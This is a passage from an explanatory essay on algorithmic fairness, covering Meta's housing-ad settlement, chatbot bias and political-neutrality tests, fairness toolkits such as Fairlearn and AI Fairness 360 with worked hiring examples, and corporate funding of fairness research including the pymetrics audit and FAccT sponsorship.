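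Meta can meet the target without giving people equal access to housing. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement's measure counts views, not people. Showing an advertisement to one black user five times has the same effect on the measure as showing it to five black users once each. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing housing advertisements to fewer people in every group. The researchers tested the system by buying real advertisements and found that it reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative they designed did better on both reach and cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

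The measure also takes the eligible audience as given. If an advertiser picks a mostly white area, ads delivered evenly within it will still go mostly to white people. The settlement restricted targeting options for housing ads for this reason, but it could not end residential segregation. The court's oversight was due to end in June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the system.

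### Chatbots and users' names

A chatbot that mostly answers questions makes no single favourable decision to count, so selection rates are not much use for it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers instead asked whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. A chatbot may learn a name from an email the user wants help with, or remember it from an earlier conversation. The researchers took requests from real conversations and generated answers to each one under names that suggested different sexes or races. They used a second language model to look for differences that reflected harmful stereotypes, so that staff did not have to read private conversations.

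The overall quality of answers did not differ between groups. When a name changed an answer, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time. When asked to suggest projects for "ECE", one older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

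This resembles counterfactual fairness, under which a person should receive the same decision they would have received if their race or sex had been different. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise chose fairness measures for a credit-rating system. They picked counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times, followed by a measure of their own design, 28 times. AI experts more often choose group measures such as demographic parity, which are easier to apply and more common in legal work. Counterfactual fairness is easier to test in a chatbot, where a developer can change the name and run the request again, than in lending, where someone would have to work out how a woman's income and credit history would have differed had she been a man.

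OpenAI's result is encouraging, but it covers only how a chatbot treats its user. It doesn't show how the chatbot treats people the user asks about, such as whether it would rank an employer's job applicants fairly. The second model's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones. Outsiders can change the names in requests they write themselves, but only the company can use its users' private conversations.

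Developers also report the results of bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions that New York University researchers released in 2021. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Other versions supply the missing fact, which may contradict the stereotype about older people, so a model cannot do well by always declining to answer. Leading models now correctly answer nearly all the questions that lack enough information, so the test is of little use for comparing them. Its format also differs from how people normally use chatbots, since they seldom ask multiple-choice questions about strangers.

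### Political bias and the "woke AI" order

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of a different kind of fairness, whether a chatbot treats political views even-handedly.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 500 on 100 topics, worded from five political angles | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, asking for the same task from opposing sides |
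| Signs of bias | Stating its own opinions, covering one side, inflaming or dismissing the user's view, refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other, ignoring opposing arguments, refusing |
| Who graded the answers | An OpenAI model | An Anthropic model |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

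These models have since been replaced, but the choices behind the tests still matter. A chatbot that gives its own opinion equally often on both sides would do badly on OpenAI's test but could do well on Anthropic's main one. Both tests concentrate on American politics. Equal treatment is also a questionable aim when one side has much better evidence, since a chatbot could treat a false claim the same way as a true one. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, but the figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

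Each company used its own model as the grader, which could favour answers in that model's style. Anthropic repeated its grading with other models, including one of OpenAI's, and two competitors still scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic also released the test for others to run.

By then the US government had adopted its own definition. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts it opposes. Vendors must accept these principles in their contracts and may have to pay for removing a model that violates them. They can show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model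 or their test results, so a company's own measure of political bias can help it win government business. Both companies had worked on the problem before the order, and the timing alone does not show that the order prompted them to publish.

The order cites a real failure from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially varied pictures of America's founders and of Vikings. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. But the order also treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" in a model's output as part of the problem. If an image generator draws nearly every engineer as a man, many fairness researchers would call that bias and want the developer to correct it. Under the order, the correction could itself count as bias. The government is entitled to demand accurate products,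 but it also makes a political choice when it calls one side's contested ideas ideological and its own neutral. The order formally applies only to federal purchases of language models, though a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions may apply the same standard to everyone.

### The companies' case for choosing

Companies argue that they should choose the measures because they have the data and expertise, and because they need something they can calculate and defend in court. Researchers have given them few finished alternatives. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that most proposed methods were still far from ready for industrial use. Even a mathematically attractive measure is unusable if a team cannot obtain the inputs.

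The argument about data is strongest for chatbots, since only the developer sees the full range of real conversations. It is weaker for Meta, which found a way to estimate race once a settlement required it. Outside researchers also managed to test Meta's system by buying advertisements. Data may therefore be missing because a company chose not to collect it. This does not mean every company should record users' race. Some of the ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* feared that a law requiring all platforms to collect such data would make matters worse. Estimating race for whole audiences carries less risk than recording it for each person.

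Companies' expertise is a good argument for letting them choose their own fairness measures only if their experts have a say in the choice. Most of the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed had to rely on persuasion. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about their employers' responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the result fits what the specialists said.

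The hiring vendors chose a measure that was easy to calculate but that courts do not treat as decisive. They had few better options, because no single number guarantees that a company is legally safe. Engineers who tried fairness software asked one specialist whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Many ethics staff wanted regulation partly for that reason. Meta's settlement set a number and the system changed, although the number measured views instead of people reached. The "woke AI" order set out only principles, so companies are left to design the tests that show they comply.

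## Fairness software and the choices built into it

Many teams download a fairness toolkit instead of writing their own code to compare groups. A toolkit is a free software package that calculates fairness measures and often changes a model to improve them. IBM, Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and several universities have released toolkits. The user chooses the measure, but the toolkit's developers have already decided which measures to offer, how to reduce each one to a number, and what the default settings are. The same model can pass or fail a fairness test depending on those decisions. There is good evidence that many beginners accept the results without question, but much less evidence that companies designed the measures to suit themselves.

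### How a toolkit works

For each person in a test set, the user gives the software the model's prediction, the true outcome and a group label such as sex. The software counts the true and false positives and negatives in each group, turns the counts into rates, and compares the rates between groups by subtracting or dividing.

Any of these inputs can be missing or wrong. Employers rarely have outcomes for the applicants they reject, and many companies don't record users' race. If managers have underrated women, the software will still calculate error rates from those ratings.

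Some toolkits can also correct a system, and they do it at one of three points. The first is before training. A method in IBM's toolkit called reweighing makes some records count for more than others:

weight = (people in the group × people with the rating) ÷ (all people × people in the group with the rating)

Suppose an employer has records of 200 staff, half of them women, and managers rated 100 of them as good, 30 women and 70 men. Each woman with a good rating gets a weight of (100 × 100) ÷ (200 × 30) ≈ 1.67, and each man with a good rating gets 0.71. In the weighted data, good ratings are equally common among women and men. The weighting improves the data if managers underrated women, but introduces an error if the ratings were accurate.

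The second point is during training, when the software looks for the most accurate model that keeps the gap between groups below a limit. Fairness experts at companies described the reverse rule, which limits the loss to the business and sets no maximum gap.

The third is after training, when the user can leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. This works even with a model bought from a vendor, but the user has to know which group each new applicant belongs to. It can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex.

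### The main toolkits

| Toolkit | Who runs it | What it measures | What it can correct | A choice built into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | IBM released it in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020 | 71 measures in its early version | Nine methods in that version, covering all three points | The user must name a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft started it in 2018; a community has run it since 2021 | Any measure the user supplies, group by group | All three points | Its cut-off tool aims for demographic parity unless the user picks another measure |
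| What-If Tool | Google | Error rates and selection rates, in interactive charts | Lets the user try different cut-offs | It starts with equal costs for false positives and false negatives |
| Fairness Indicators | Google | Error rates at several cut-offs | Nothing | It works most easily with Google's own machine-learning software |
| LiFT | LinkedIn | Gaps in training data and in results | Rankings | It runs on Spark, a system for very large data sets |
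| Aequitas | The University of Chicago released it in 2018 | Selection rates and error rates | Nothing at first; later versions added methods | It accepts a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25 on every measure |

These starting points build in judgments about fairness. A user who accepts Fairlearn's default chooses demographic parity, perhaps without noticing. Assuming equal costs for both kinds of mistake would be a poor choice for a tool like COMPAS, because a missed reoffender is estimated to cost at least 2.6 times as much as a false alarm. US agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for selection rates, but Aequitas also applies the rule's threshold to error rates.

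The toolkits also suit different users. In *Industry analysis AI fairness toolkits landscape*, RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, considered AI Fairness 360 the most comprehensive. But it found that toolkits that correct bias require some expertise in fairness, while those that teach beginners don't correct it.

Many toolkits do not last. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 fairness tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Companies had produced 43% of them, universities 40% and individuals the rest. Only 32% were still active, and 53% had become inactive within three years. Companies or other organisations outside academia usually backed the best-maintained tools.

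AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas were still active in that study, while interest in the What-If Tool had declined after an early peak. The data stop in 2024, so anyone choosing a toolkit now would need to check when its code last changed. Mim and colleagues also found a surge of work in 2023 and 2024 on tools for testing language models, which the older toolkits do not handle well.

### One model, several verdicts

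Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. A model selects 50 men, of whom 45 are qualified, and 45 women, of whom 30 are qualified.

| | Men | Women | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% | 5 |
| True-positive rate | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 30 |
| False-positive rate | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% | 20 |
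| Positive predictive value | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 30 ÷ 45 ≈ 67% | 23 |

The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, so the model passes the four-fifths rule, but it fails equalized odds and predictive parity by a wide margin. A qualified woman has a 40% chance of rejection, compared with 10% for a qualified man. The selection rates don't show this because the model rejects 20 qualified women but also selects 15 unqualified ones, and the two errors nearly cancel out in the total.

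Even two toolkits that test for equalized odds can disagree. When women's false-positive rate is 20 points higher than men's and their true-positive rate is 30 points lower, Fairlearn's summary number is the larger of the two gaps, 30 points. AI Fairness 360 has a summary number that averages the two differences with their signs, which gives (20 − 30) ÷ 2 = −5 points. IBM's online demonstration of the toolkit would count that as fair, because it is within 10 points of zero. The toolkit also has a version of this number that ignores the signs and gives 25 points, but the user has to know to ask for it.

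Correcting the model raises the same problem. To achieve demographic parity, the model must select five more women. Even if all five are qualified, women's true-positive rate rises to 70% (35 of 50), still 20 points below men's.

If the user wants equal true-positive rates instead, the model must select 15 more qualified women, and the lower cut-off will probably admit some unqualified women. If the model still selects one unqualified woman for every two qualified women, the total rises to 67 or 68 women. The impact ratio for men is then about 0.74, so the model fails the four-fifths rule, now to the disadvantage of men.

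The model is right about 90 of the 100 men but only 65 of the 100 women. More accurate predictions for women would narrow the gaps in error rates without favouring either group, but improving accuracy usually requires better data, which a toolkit cannot supply.

### What happens when people use them

Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits and asked practitioners what they needed, first in a focus group, then in interviews and a survey. Thirunahari summarises the results in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. The toolkits took a long time to learn, gave little help with choosing a measure and were hard to fit into existing systems. Some gave too much information and others oversimplified it. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could create false confidence in a flawed model.

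For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners think aloud as they used fairness toolkits, then ran a survey with 21 to 56 answers per question. Most of the 11 copied example code, and five redefined the problem they were solving to suit the toolkit. Redefining the problem can be harmless, but most toolkits work best with yes-or-no decisions, so someone predicting a quantity may turn it into "high" or "low" just to get a result. In that case, the toolkit affects what the model predicts as well as how the user tests it.

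Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners as they planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Twenty already knew a fairness toolkit (Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360). The other ten did not think about fairness on their own during this task. After a tutorial on one of the toolkits, they discussed unequal results and how to reduce them in a second medical task.

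Many of them also accepted the toolkit's results uncritically. Six of the 10 beginners applied every measure without considering what it meant, or approved a model because a few arbitrarily chosen measures looked good. Four of the nine people with some experience with fairness did the same, but only two of the 11 with the most experience did. Those who had learned about fairness from researchers or mixed teams chose measures to suit the case, while half of those who had learned mainly from code did not.

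The study cannot show how much the software helped. The interviewers asked about harm throughout, and some participants said the conversation had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. Balayn and colleagues also recruited some participants through the toolkits' online forums, where people are probably more interested in fairness than most engineers.

Employers and job applicants might choose fairness measures better than engineers do, if they can understand them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested that understanding with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers built a dashboard called FairAware for a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard showed four measures and combined them into an overall score, with weights that users could change. The researchers used artificial records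 and put biases in them so they could check the participants' answers.

The 70 participants had to pick a characteristic and name the group that the program disadvantaged most. Forty-two answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. But the participants' median result on a test of how the measures and the overall score worked was 43%, barely above the 40% before they used the dashboard. People who scored well on the test were no more likely to find the right group. The only significant predictor of finding it was how long they had spent on the tasks, perhaps because careful people take longer.

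The dashboard put the worst-off groups on its main page, so users could find them without knowing how the software had ranked them. But choosing between fairness measures does require understanding them, and participants' confidence was a poor sign of understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the dashboard had a correlation of 0.51 with their familiarity with fairness measures, but only 0.26 with their test scores. They had about 15 minutes with the dashboard and nothing at stake, so people who use such a tool regularly at work might do better.

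FairAware also shows how a convention spreads. Verheyden and colleagues included the impact ratio, with its threshold of 0.8, because staff at the large company that helped design the dashboard already knew it. The threshold comes from an American guideline that has no legal force in Belgium, where most of the researchers work.

### Ethics as a job for engineers

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied the documentation of 27 toolkits for AI ethics, including most of those in the table above. Technology companies made 16 of the 27. The documents often described fairness as a social problem that takes many kinds of people to address, but most of the toolkits supported only technical work by engineers and data scientists. A Microsoft guide told teams to seek information from people whom a system might harm, but didn't explain how to find or approach them. Toolkits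 that gave outsiders a role usually had them supply information, with no power to change the design.

The toolkits also offered little help to engineers whose managers disagree with them. Deon, a checklist for data scientists, assumed that developers "have influence over how data science gets done". Even fairness specialists at large companies often lack that influence. Only one of the 27 toolkits, by the designer Kat Zhou, gave workers help with organising. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gave community groups questions to ask officials and vendors.

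It may seem unreasonable to expect software to fix office politics, and some developers are frank about their toolkits' limits. The documentation for AI Fairness 360 says its contents "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, points out that people choose what a model includes and which fairness constraints to apply. But it is fair to criticize a toolkit that promises more, such as Aequitas, which produces a report that declares a model fair if it passes every measure in the report.

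Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety and set out to find gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do. They studied documents rather than people at work. Their account still fits the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, in which practitioners became more critical through contact with other people and less often through code.

### Open code and company influence

Companies can reply that they have given their code away, so anyone can use it to check them. We can see the disagreement over equalized odds in the hiring example only because IBM and the Fairlearn developers publish their formulas. Facebook, by contrast, built a tool called Fairness Flow for its own staff. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, the researcher Os Keyes objected that it was unclear whether the tool could handle people who belong to more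 than one group. Anyone can answer that question about Fairlearn by reading its code.

Open code also makes it harder for a company to keep control of a toolkit. Microsoft no longer runs Fairlearn, and programmers had made 838 copies of AI Fairness 360 on GitHub, which they can change. But outsiders still need data to test a company's product. ProPublica could test COMPAS because a county had to release its records, and no toolkit would have helped without them. A company can also run an open toolkit in private and publish only the measures on which its product does well.

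Company influence is clearest in which tools are maintained and which are convenient to use. Practitioners told Balayn and colleagues that they looked for frequent updates and a good fit with their existing software, and large companies can provide both. Google designed its toolkits to work with its own machine-learning software, and Amazon includes bias measures in a product it sells. The hiring company pymetrics released an open tool, audit-AI, based on the same US employment guidelines that the company used to defend its own assessments. These companies had practical reasons for their choices, but as a result, teams often start with the measures that their supplier has made easiest to use.

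There is little evidence that companies chose fairness measures to make their products look good, and academics invented most of the measures. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how users of IBM's and Microsoft's toolkits thought about harm, but comparing two company toolkits cannot show what a toolkit free of company influence would do. Aequitas is a better comparison because a university team built it, and it also relies on numerical measures and a fixed threshold. Any fairness software, whoever wrote it, would need data on outcomes and group labels, and could not determine which mistakes matter most.

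The narrow view of fairness is also common in research, which makes it harder to blame on company toolkits, although companies also employ and fund many of the researchers. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 reviews of software-engineering research. All of them defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and only 19 also considered whether the process of deciding was fair. The 25 works it examined from fields such as law and sociology discussed history and power more.

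## Company money in fairness research

Companies pay for much of the research on whether algorithms are fair. They employ some of the researchers, give grants to others, and sponsor the conferences where both groups present their work. They also control data and computing power that researchers need. These ties are common and fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether they change what researchers find. There is little direct evidence that they do in fairness research. The clearest documented interference comes from companies reviewing their own employees' papers before publication.

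The evidence that company money biases research is much stronger in medicine than in algorithmic fairness. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews which found that company-sponsored clinical trials are more likely to produce results that suit the sponsor. Even rigorous trials can be part of this pattern, because the bias can come from which results researchers publish and how they interpret them. Tobacco companies funded research into heredity and cancer, and their lawyers then cited it as a reason to doubt the link between smoking and lung disease. Nobody seems to have compared large numbers of fairness studies in this way, so the medical evidence is a good reason to look for bias in fairness research but doesn't show that it exists there.

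### Salaries and grants

The best-known count of company ties covers machine learning as a whole. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, is based on 100 highly cited papers published at two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The team recorded who employed and funded the papers' authors, and identified the values the authors appealed to when justifying their work. Nearly 80% of the 2018–19 papers had company ties through employment or funding, a figure Klaudia Jaźwińska quotes in Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* The most common values included performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 papers connected the work to a need in society, one discussed possible harm, and none named justice as a value.

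Birhane and colleagues argue that the favoured values suit large technology companies and may push out others, such as justice. That is plausible, since a company can sell accuracy and efficiency more easily than justice. But if none of the papers named justice, those without company ties omitted it too, so the figures cannot show that company money caused the omission.

Looking only at highly cited papers also overstates how much of the field companies fund. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), Max Gnewuch and colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. That is far below the 80% that Birhane and colleagues found, partly because they also counted authors who worked for companies.

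*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the main source on company funding of fairness researchers. They searched the CVs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities for links to large technology companies. Among 33 professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness and whose funding the Abdallas could trace, 58% had received money from such a company. The share rises to 97% if past jobs and funding received as a student also count.

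Those two percentages cover very different relationships with companies. A professor who was an intern at Google ten years ago has less reason to please the company than one whose laboratory depends on Google for its next grant. Princeton CITP's article reports that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding, but that figure also appears to come from the Abdallas' broader count, which includes past employment and covers only the four universities.

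Many researchers hold university and company posts at the same time. Alexandra Chouldechova, who derived the formula that explains the COMPAS dispute, was at both Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research by 2023. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, replying to Jaźwińska, suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' research agenda, rather than the reverse. He saw no sign that companies control research on uncontroversial technical topics, such as making models more reliable. But he thought universities must act as a counterweight on questions about who gains and loses power from AI, and that companies funding such work should have no role in its detailed direction.

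Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed more than six million articles for *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They found that most AI companies had published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and that the leading ones published far less on them than on conventional AI. The study could not count work that companies keep private. Even so, companies are unlikely to dominate the subject through their own papers when they publish so few. They are more likely to influence it through the academics they fund or the topics they decline to fund.

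Readers can allow for a financial tie only if they know about it. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) examined disclosure in a neighbouring field in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. About half of the papers in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of those ties were not disclosed. Papers with ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This finding comes closer than a count of grants to showing that industry ties change what researchers study, but researchers already interested in other topics may be more likely to seek out companies.

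### Computing power, data and internal review

Companies have far more computing power than universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. This gap in computing power matters less for fairness research than for some other kinds. ProPublica tested COMPAS with court records and ordinary statistics, and Buolamwini and Gebru needed 1,270 photographs. But a researcher who wants to know how a change in training data affects bias in a leading chatbot would have to train a very large model, and few universities can afford to.

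Control of data is often a more serious obstacle. Young and colleagues point out that researchers who want to study a company from the inside often have to sign nondisclosure agreements, which limit what they can publish. A company can also withdraw outside researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. Facebook said the extension threatened users' privacy.

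Internal review gives a company the most direct control, because it can stop an employee's paper or ask for changes. The dispute that ended with Timnit Gebru's departure from Google began with such a review. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra check for "sensitive topics", including face analysis and the classification of people by race or gender. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding real challenges. The researchers later removed all references to Google products from the paper.

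Here the company changed what readers saw, a form of influence that can't be found by counting salaries or grants. Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, such as protecting trade secrets and private data, but those reasons do not justify requests to change a paper's tone. Outsiders cannot tell how often such requests succeed, because earlier drafts usually stay private.

### The pymetrics audit

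Outside researchers can sometimes examine a product closely if the company agrees. In 2020, the hiring vendor pymetrics, which based its fairness claims on the four-fifths rule, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University for such an audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

Pymetrics asks an employer's best-performing staff, typically 50 to 100 people, to play 12 online games based on psychological studies. It trains a model to distinguish these employees from other players, and uses the model to score applicants who play the same games. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tests it on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and race. It told the auditors that it releases a model only if the lowest impact ratio is at least 0.8, both when the top half of players pass and when only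 the top 30% do.

The auditors investigated five questions:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Does the model use sex or race as an input? | No |
| Could an employer get a biased model approved by supplying distorted staff data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could someone at pymetrics release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist reviewed each model |
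| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other methods of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratios |

The auditors concluded, with some reservations, that pymetrics had passed. They could not confirm that the players in the test set resembled real applicants. They also assumed that the company had given them genuine code and data, although they watched a live demonstration to check that its staff used the same process.

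The scope left out several harder questions. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They did not examine whether the games measure anything useful for a job, or how pymetrics monitors models once employers are using them. They also did not test groups defined by both race and sex, which can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass |
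|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Black applicants | 50 | 35 |

Women pass at a rate of 42.5% and men at 50%, an impact ratio of 0.85. The ratio for black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.85. The model passes both tests, even though black women are selected at only 0.70 times the rate of black men, white women or white men. Pymetrics had been interested in testing such combined groups, but US regulators did not require it, and the company could have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard that was not in the regulations.

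Wilson and colleagues took several steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from the company. The contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. It also gave them the final say over the text. They published the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*.

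Young and colleagues objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its limits, and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. They doubted that the paper would have appeared if the results had contradicted the company. They also thought the auditors had accepted a very narrow definition of fairness and ignored the unequal power of employers and job applicants. An employer, for example, can use a product like this to defend itself against discrimination claims. Pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited".

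The auditors had asked other academics for advice on the problem of payment. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and that it would be wrong to expect graduate students to work for nothing. They also said that the pymetrics employees helped with the background, design and discussion of the paper but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The four Northeastern researchers wrote a separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without co-authors from the company. Some of the same researchers also test companies without permission.

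Young and colleagues did not find an error in the audit, and accepted that a different arrangement might have produced the same result. Their doubt that an unfavourable paper would have appeared is speculation, given what the contract allowed. The criticism of the audit's scope is stronger, because even an honest auditor can give a company a helpful result if the company agrees only to questions it expects to answer well. The audit showed that pymetrics' software did what the company claimed on one fairness measure, but an applicant who reads that a hiring test is "independently audited" will probably assume that someone also checked whether it chooses the right people.

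Defenders are also right that company access makes some research possible. Outsiders could have played the games under different names, but they could not have read the code or tried to get a biased model past the company's checks. In exchange for that access, however, the researchers agreed to leave some questions alone.

### FAccT and its sponsors

The pymetrics paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main conference. Wilson was on its Executive Committee at the time. The reviewers did not see the authors' names, which protects against favouritism, but they may therefore not have known that pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. FAccT did not then require authors to disclose their funding during review, but it introduced more detailed disclosure in 2022.

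Young and colleagues think the FAccT conference depends too much on companies. According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a report that the conference's Executive Committee commissioned, FAccT spent $786,500 in 2022 and received $365,000 from sponsors. Companies gave $260,000 of the sponsorship money, or 71%, and foundations gave the rest. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon each gave $75,000.

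Companies normally sponsor computer science conferences. Jaźwińska looked at the sponsors of 25 leading conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind, and none of the ten was a charity or a government agency. Dietterich replied that the conferences he knew paid their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras such as student travel, so they could survive without it. FAccT could not have covered its costs from registration fees alone in 2022. Fees brought in $187,000, while the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee cost $336,500, according to the accounts.

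FAccT has sometimes turned sponsors away. In March 2021 it suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but it still took money from DeepMind, as Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* points out. In 2022 its Steering Committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors but again accepted DeepMind. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee was rejecting companies that had recently been in the news while accepting similar ones. They still advised against detailed criteria, which they thought would be hard to write and would make accepting a sponsor look more like an endorsement.

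Eighteen of the 72 people on the Steering Committee had links to companies that often sponsor conferences, including seven with links to Microsoft. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, acknowledged a conflict of interest in the review. The organisers have adopted only some of the review's 22 recommendations in FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Current sponsorship policy |
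|---|---|
| State that taking money does not mean endorsing the sponsor | Included |
| Publish the budget online, with the amount each sponsor gave | Organisers present a projected budget at the conference and share the final one in its Slack workspace |
| Let no sponsor provide more than 20% of sponsorship money | No limit |
| Set quotas for each source of money, ideally with companies providing less than half | No quotas |
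| Stop committee members from voting on sponsors that employ or fund them, or on those sponsors' competitors | No such rule |

The sponsorship policy forbids sponsors from having any say over papers, speakers, prizes or committee members. They pay into a general fund and cannot choose what it supports. A company that gives $75,000 gets public thanks, its logo at the venue and on the website, eight free registrations, and contact details for attendees who agree to share them. These benefits help companies recruit, and a student who hopes for a job at Microsoft may hesitate to criticise it.

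The main argument for sponsorship is that it helps more people attend. In 2022 FAccT spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants and another $80,000 on a diversity programme and a talk from the community. Together, these came to about as much as companies gave. Without that money, students and people from poorer countries or small charities would find it harder to come, and attendees would hear less from people affected by AI systems. Charging company employees more would help, but it might not cover other people's flights.

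Foundation grants cannot easily replace company money. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that many foundations got their money from technology fortunes and may invest in the same companies. If researchers took more of these grants, there could also be less left for charities that work directly with people harmed by algorithms. They describe company sponsorship as a kind of tax on the businesses that contribute most to the problems, although real taxes, distributed by independent public bodies, would be better.

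FAccT members are divided over company sponsorship. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports on an anonymous online poll in the summer of 2025, in which 128 people voted on statements that other members had written. On whether FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big companies, 34% agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest passed. But 72% opposed ending financial support for attendees in order to rely less on sponsors, and only 3% were in favour. At that year's conference, a speaker who criticised company funding had received a standing ovation. Opponents of sponsorship may be more vocal, or people may find it harder to defend company money in public than in an anonymous poll. Participants were a small, self-selected share of the community, so the poll cannot settle which view is more common.

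By 2025 Meta was again sponsoring FAccT, alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). FAccT listed staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Sony AI among its committee members for 2026.

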